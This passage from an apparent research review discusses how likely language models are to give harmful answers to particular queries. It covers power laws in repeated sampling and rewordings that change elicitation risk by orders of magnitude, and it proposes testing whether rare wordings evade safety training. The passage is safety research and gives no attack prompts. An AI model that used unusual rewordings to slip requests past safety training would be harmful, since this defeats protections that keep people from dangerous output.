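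The tail in this theory consists of queries that almost never succeed, while worst-query risk depends on those that succeed most often. A power law in repeated sampling therefore does not show that a few queries account for most of the risk. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the power law may arise because people design benchmarks with a range of difficulty, and because researchers focus more on results that show power laws. They do not test whether skewed training data contribute.

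Cao and colleagues connect a tail in the data with disorder in long texts, but not with harmful answers to particular queries. None of these studies compares the elicitation probability of a query with how often similar text appeared in training. Angell and colleagues' rewordings would be a useful start, because the request stays nearly the same while the risk changes by orders of magnitude. For a model with public training data, researchers could check whether the riskiest wordings are also the rarest. A correlation would not show that rarity causes the risk, since an unusual wording may also make a request look less like the harmful requests in safety training. To test that, researchers would need to change how often particular wordings appear in each stage of training and then measure the elicitation probabilities again.
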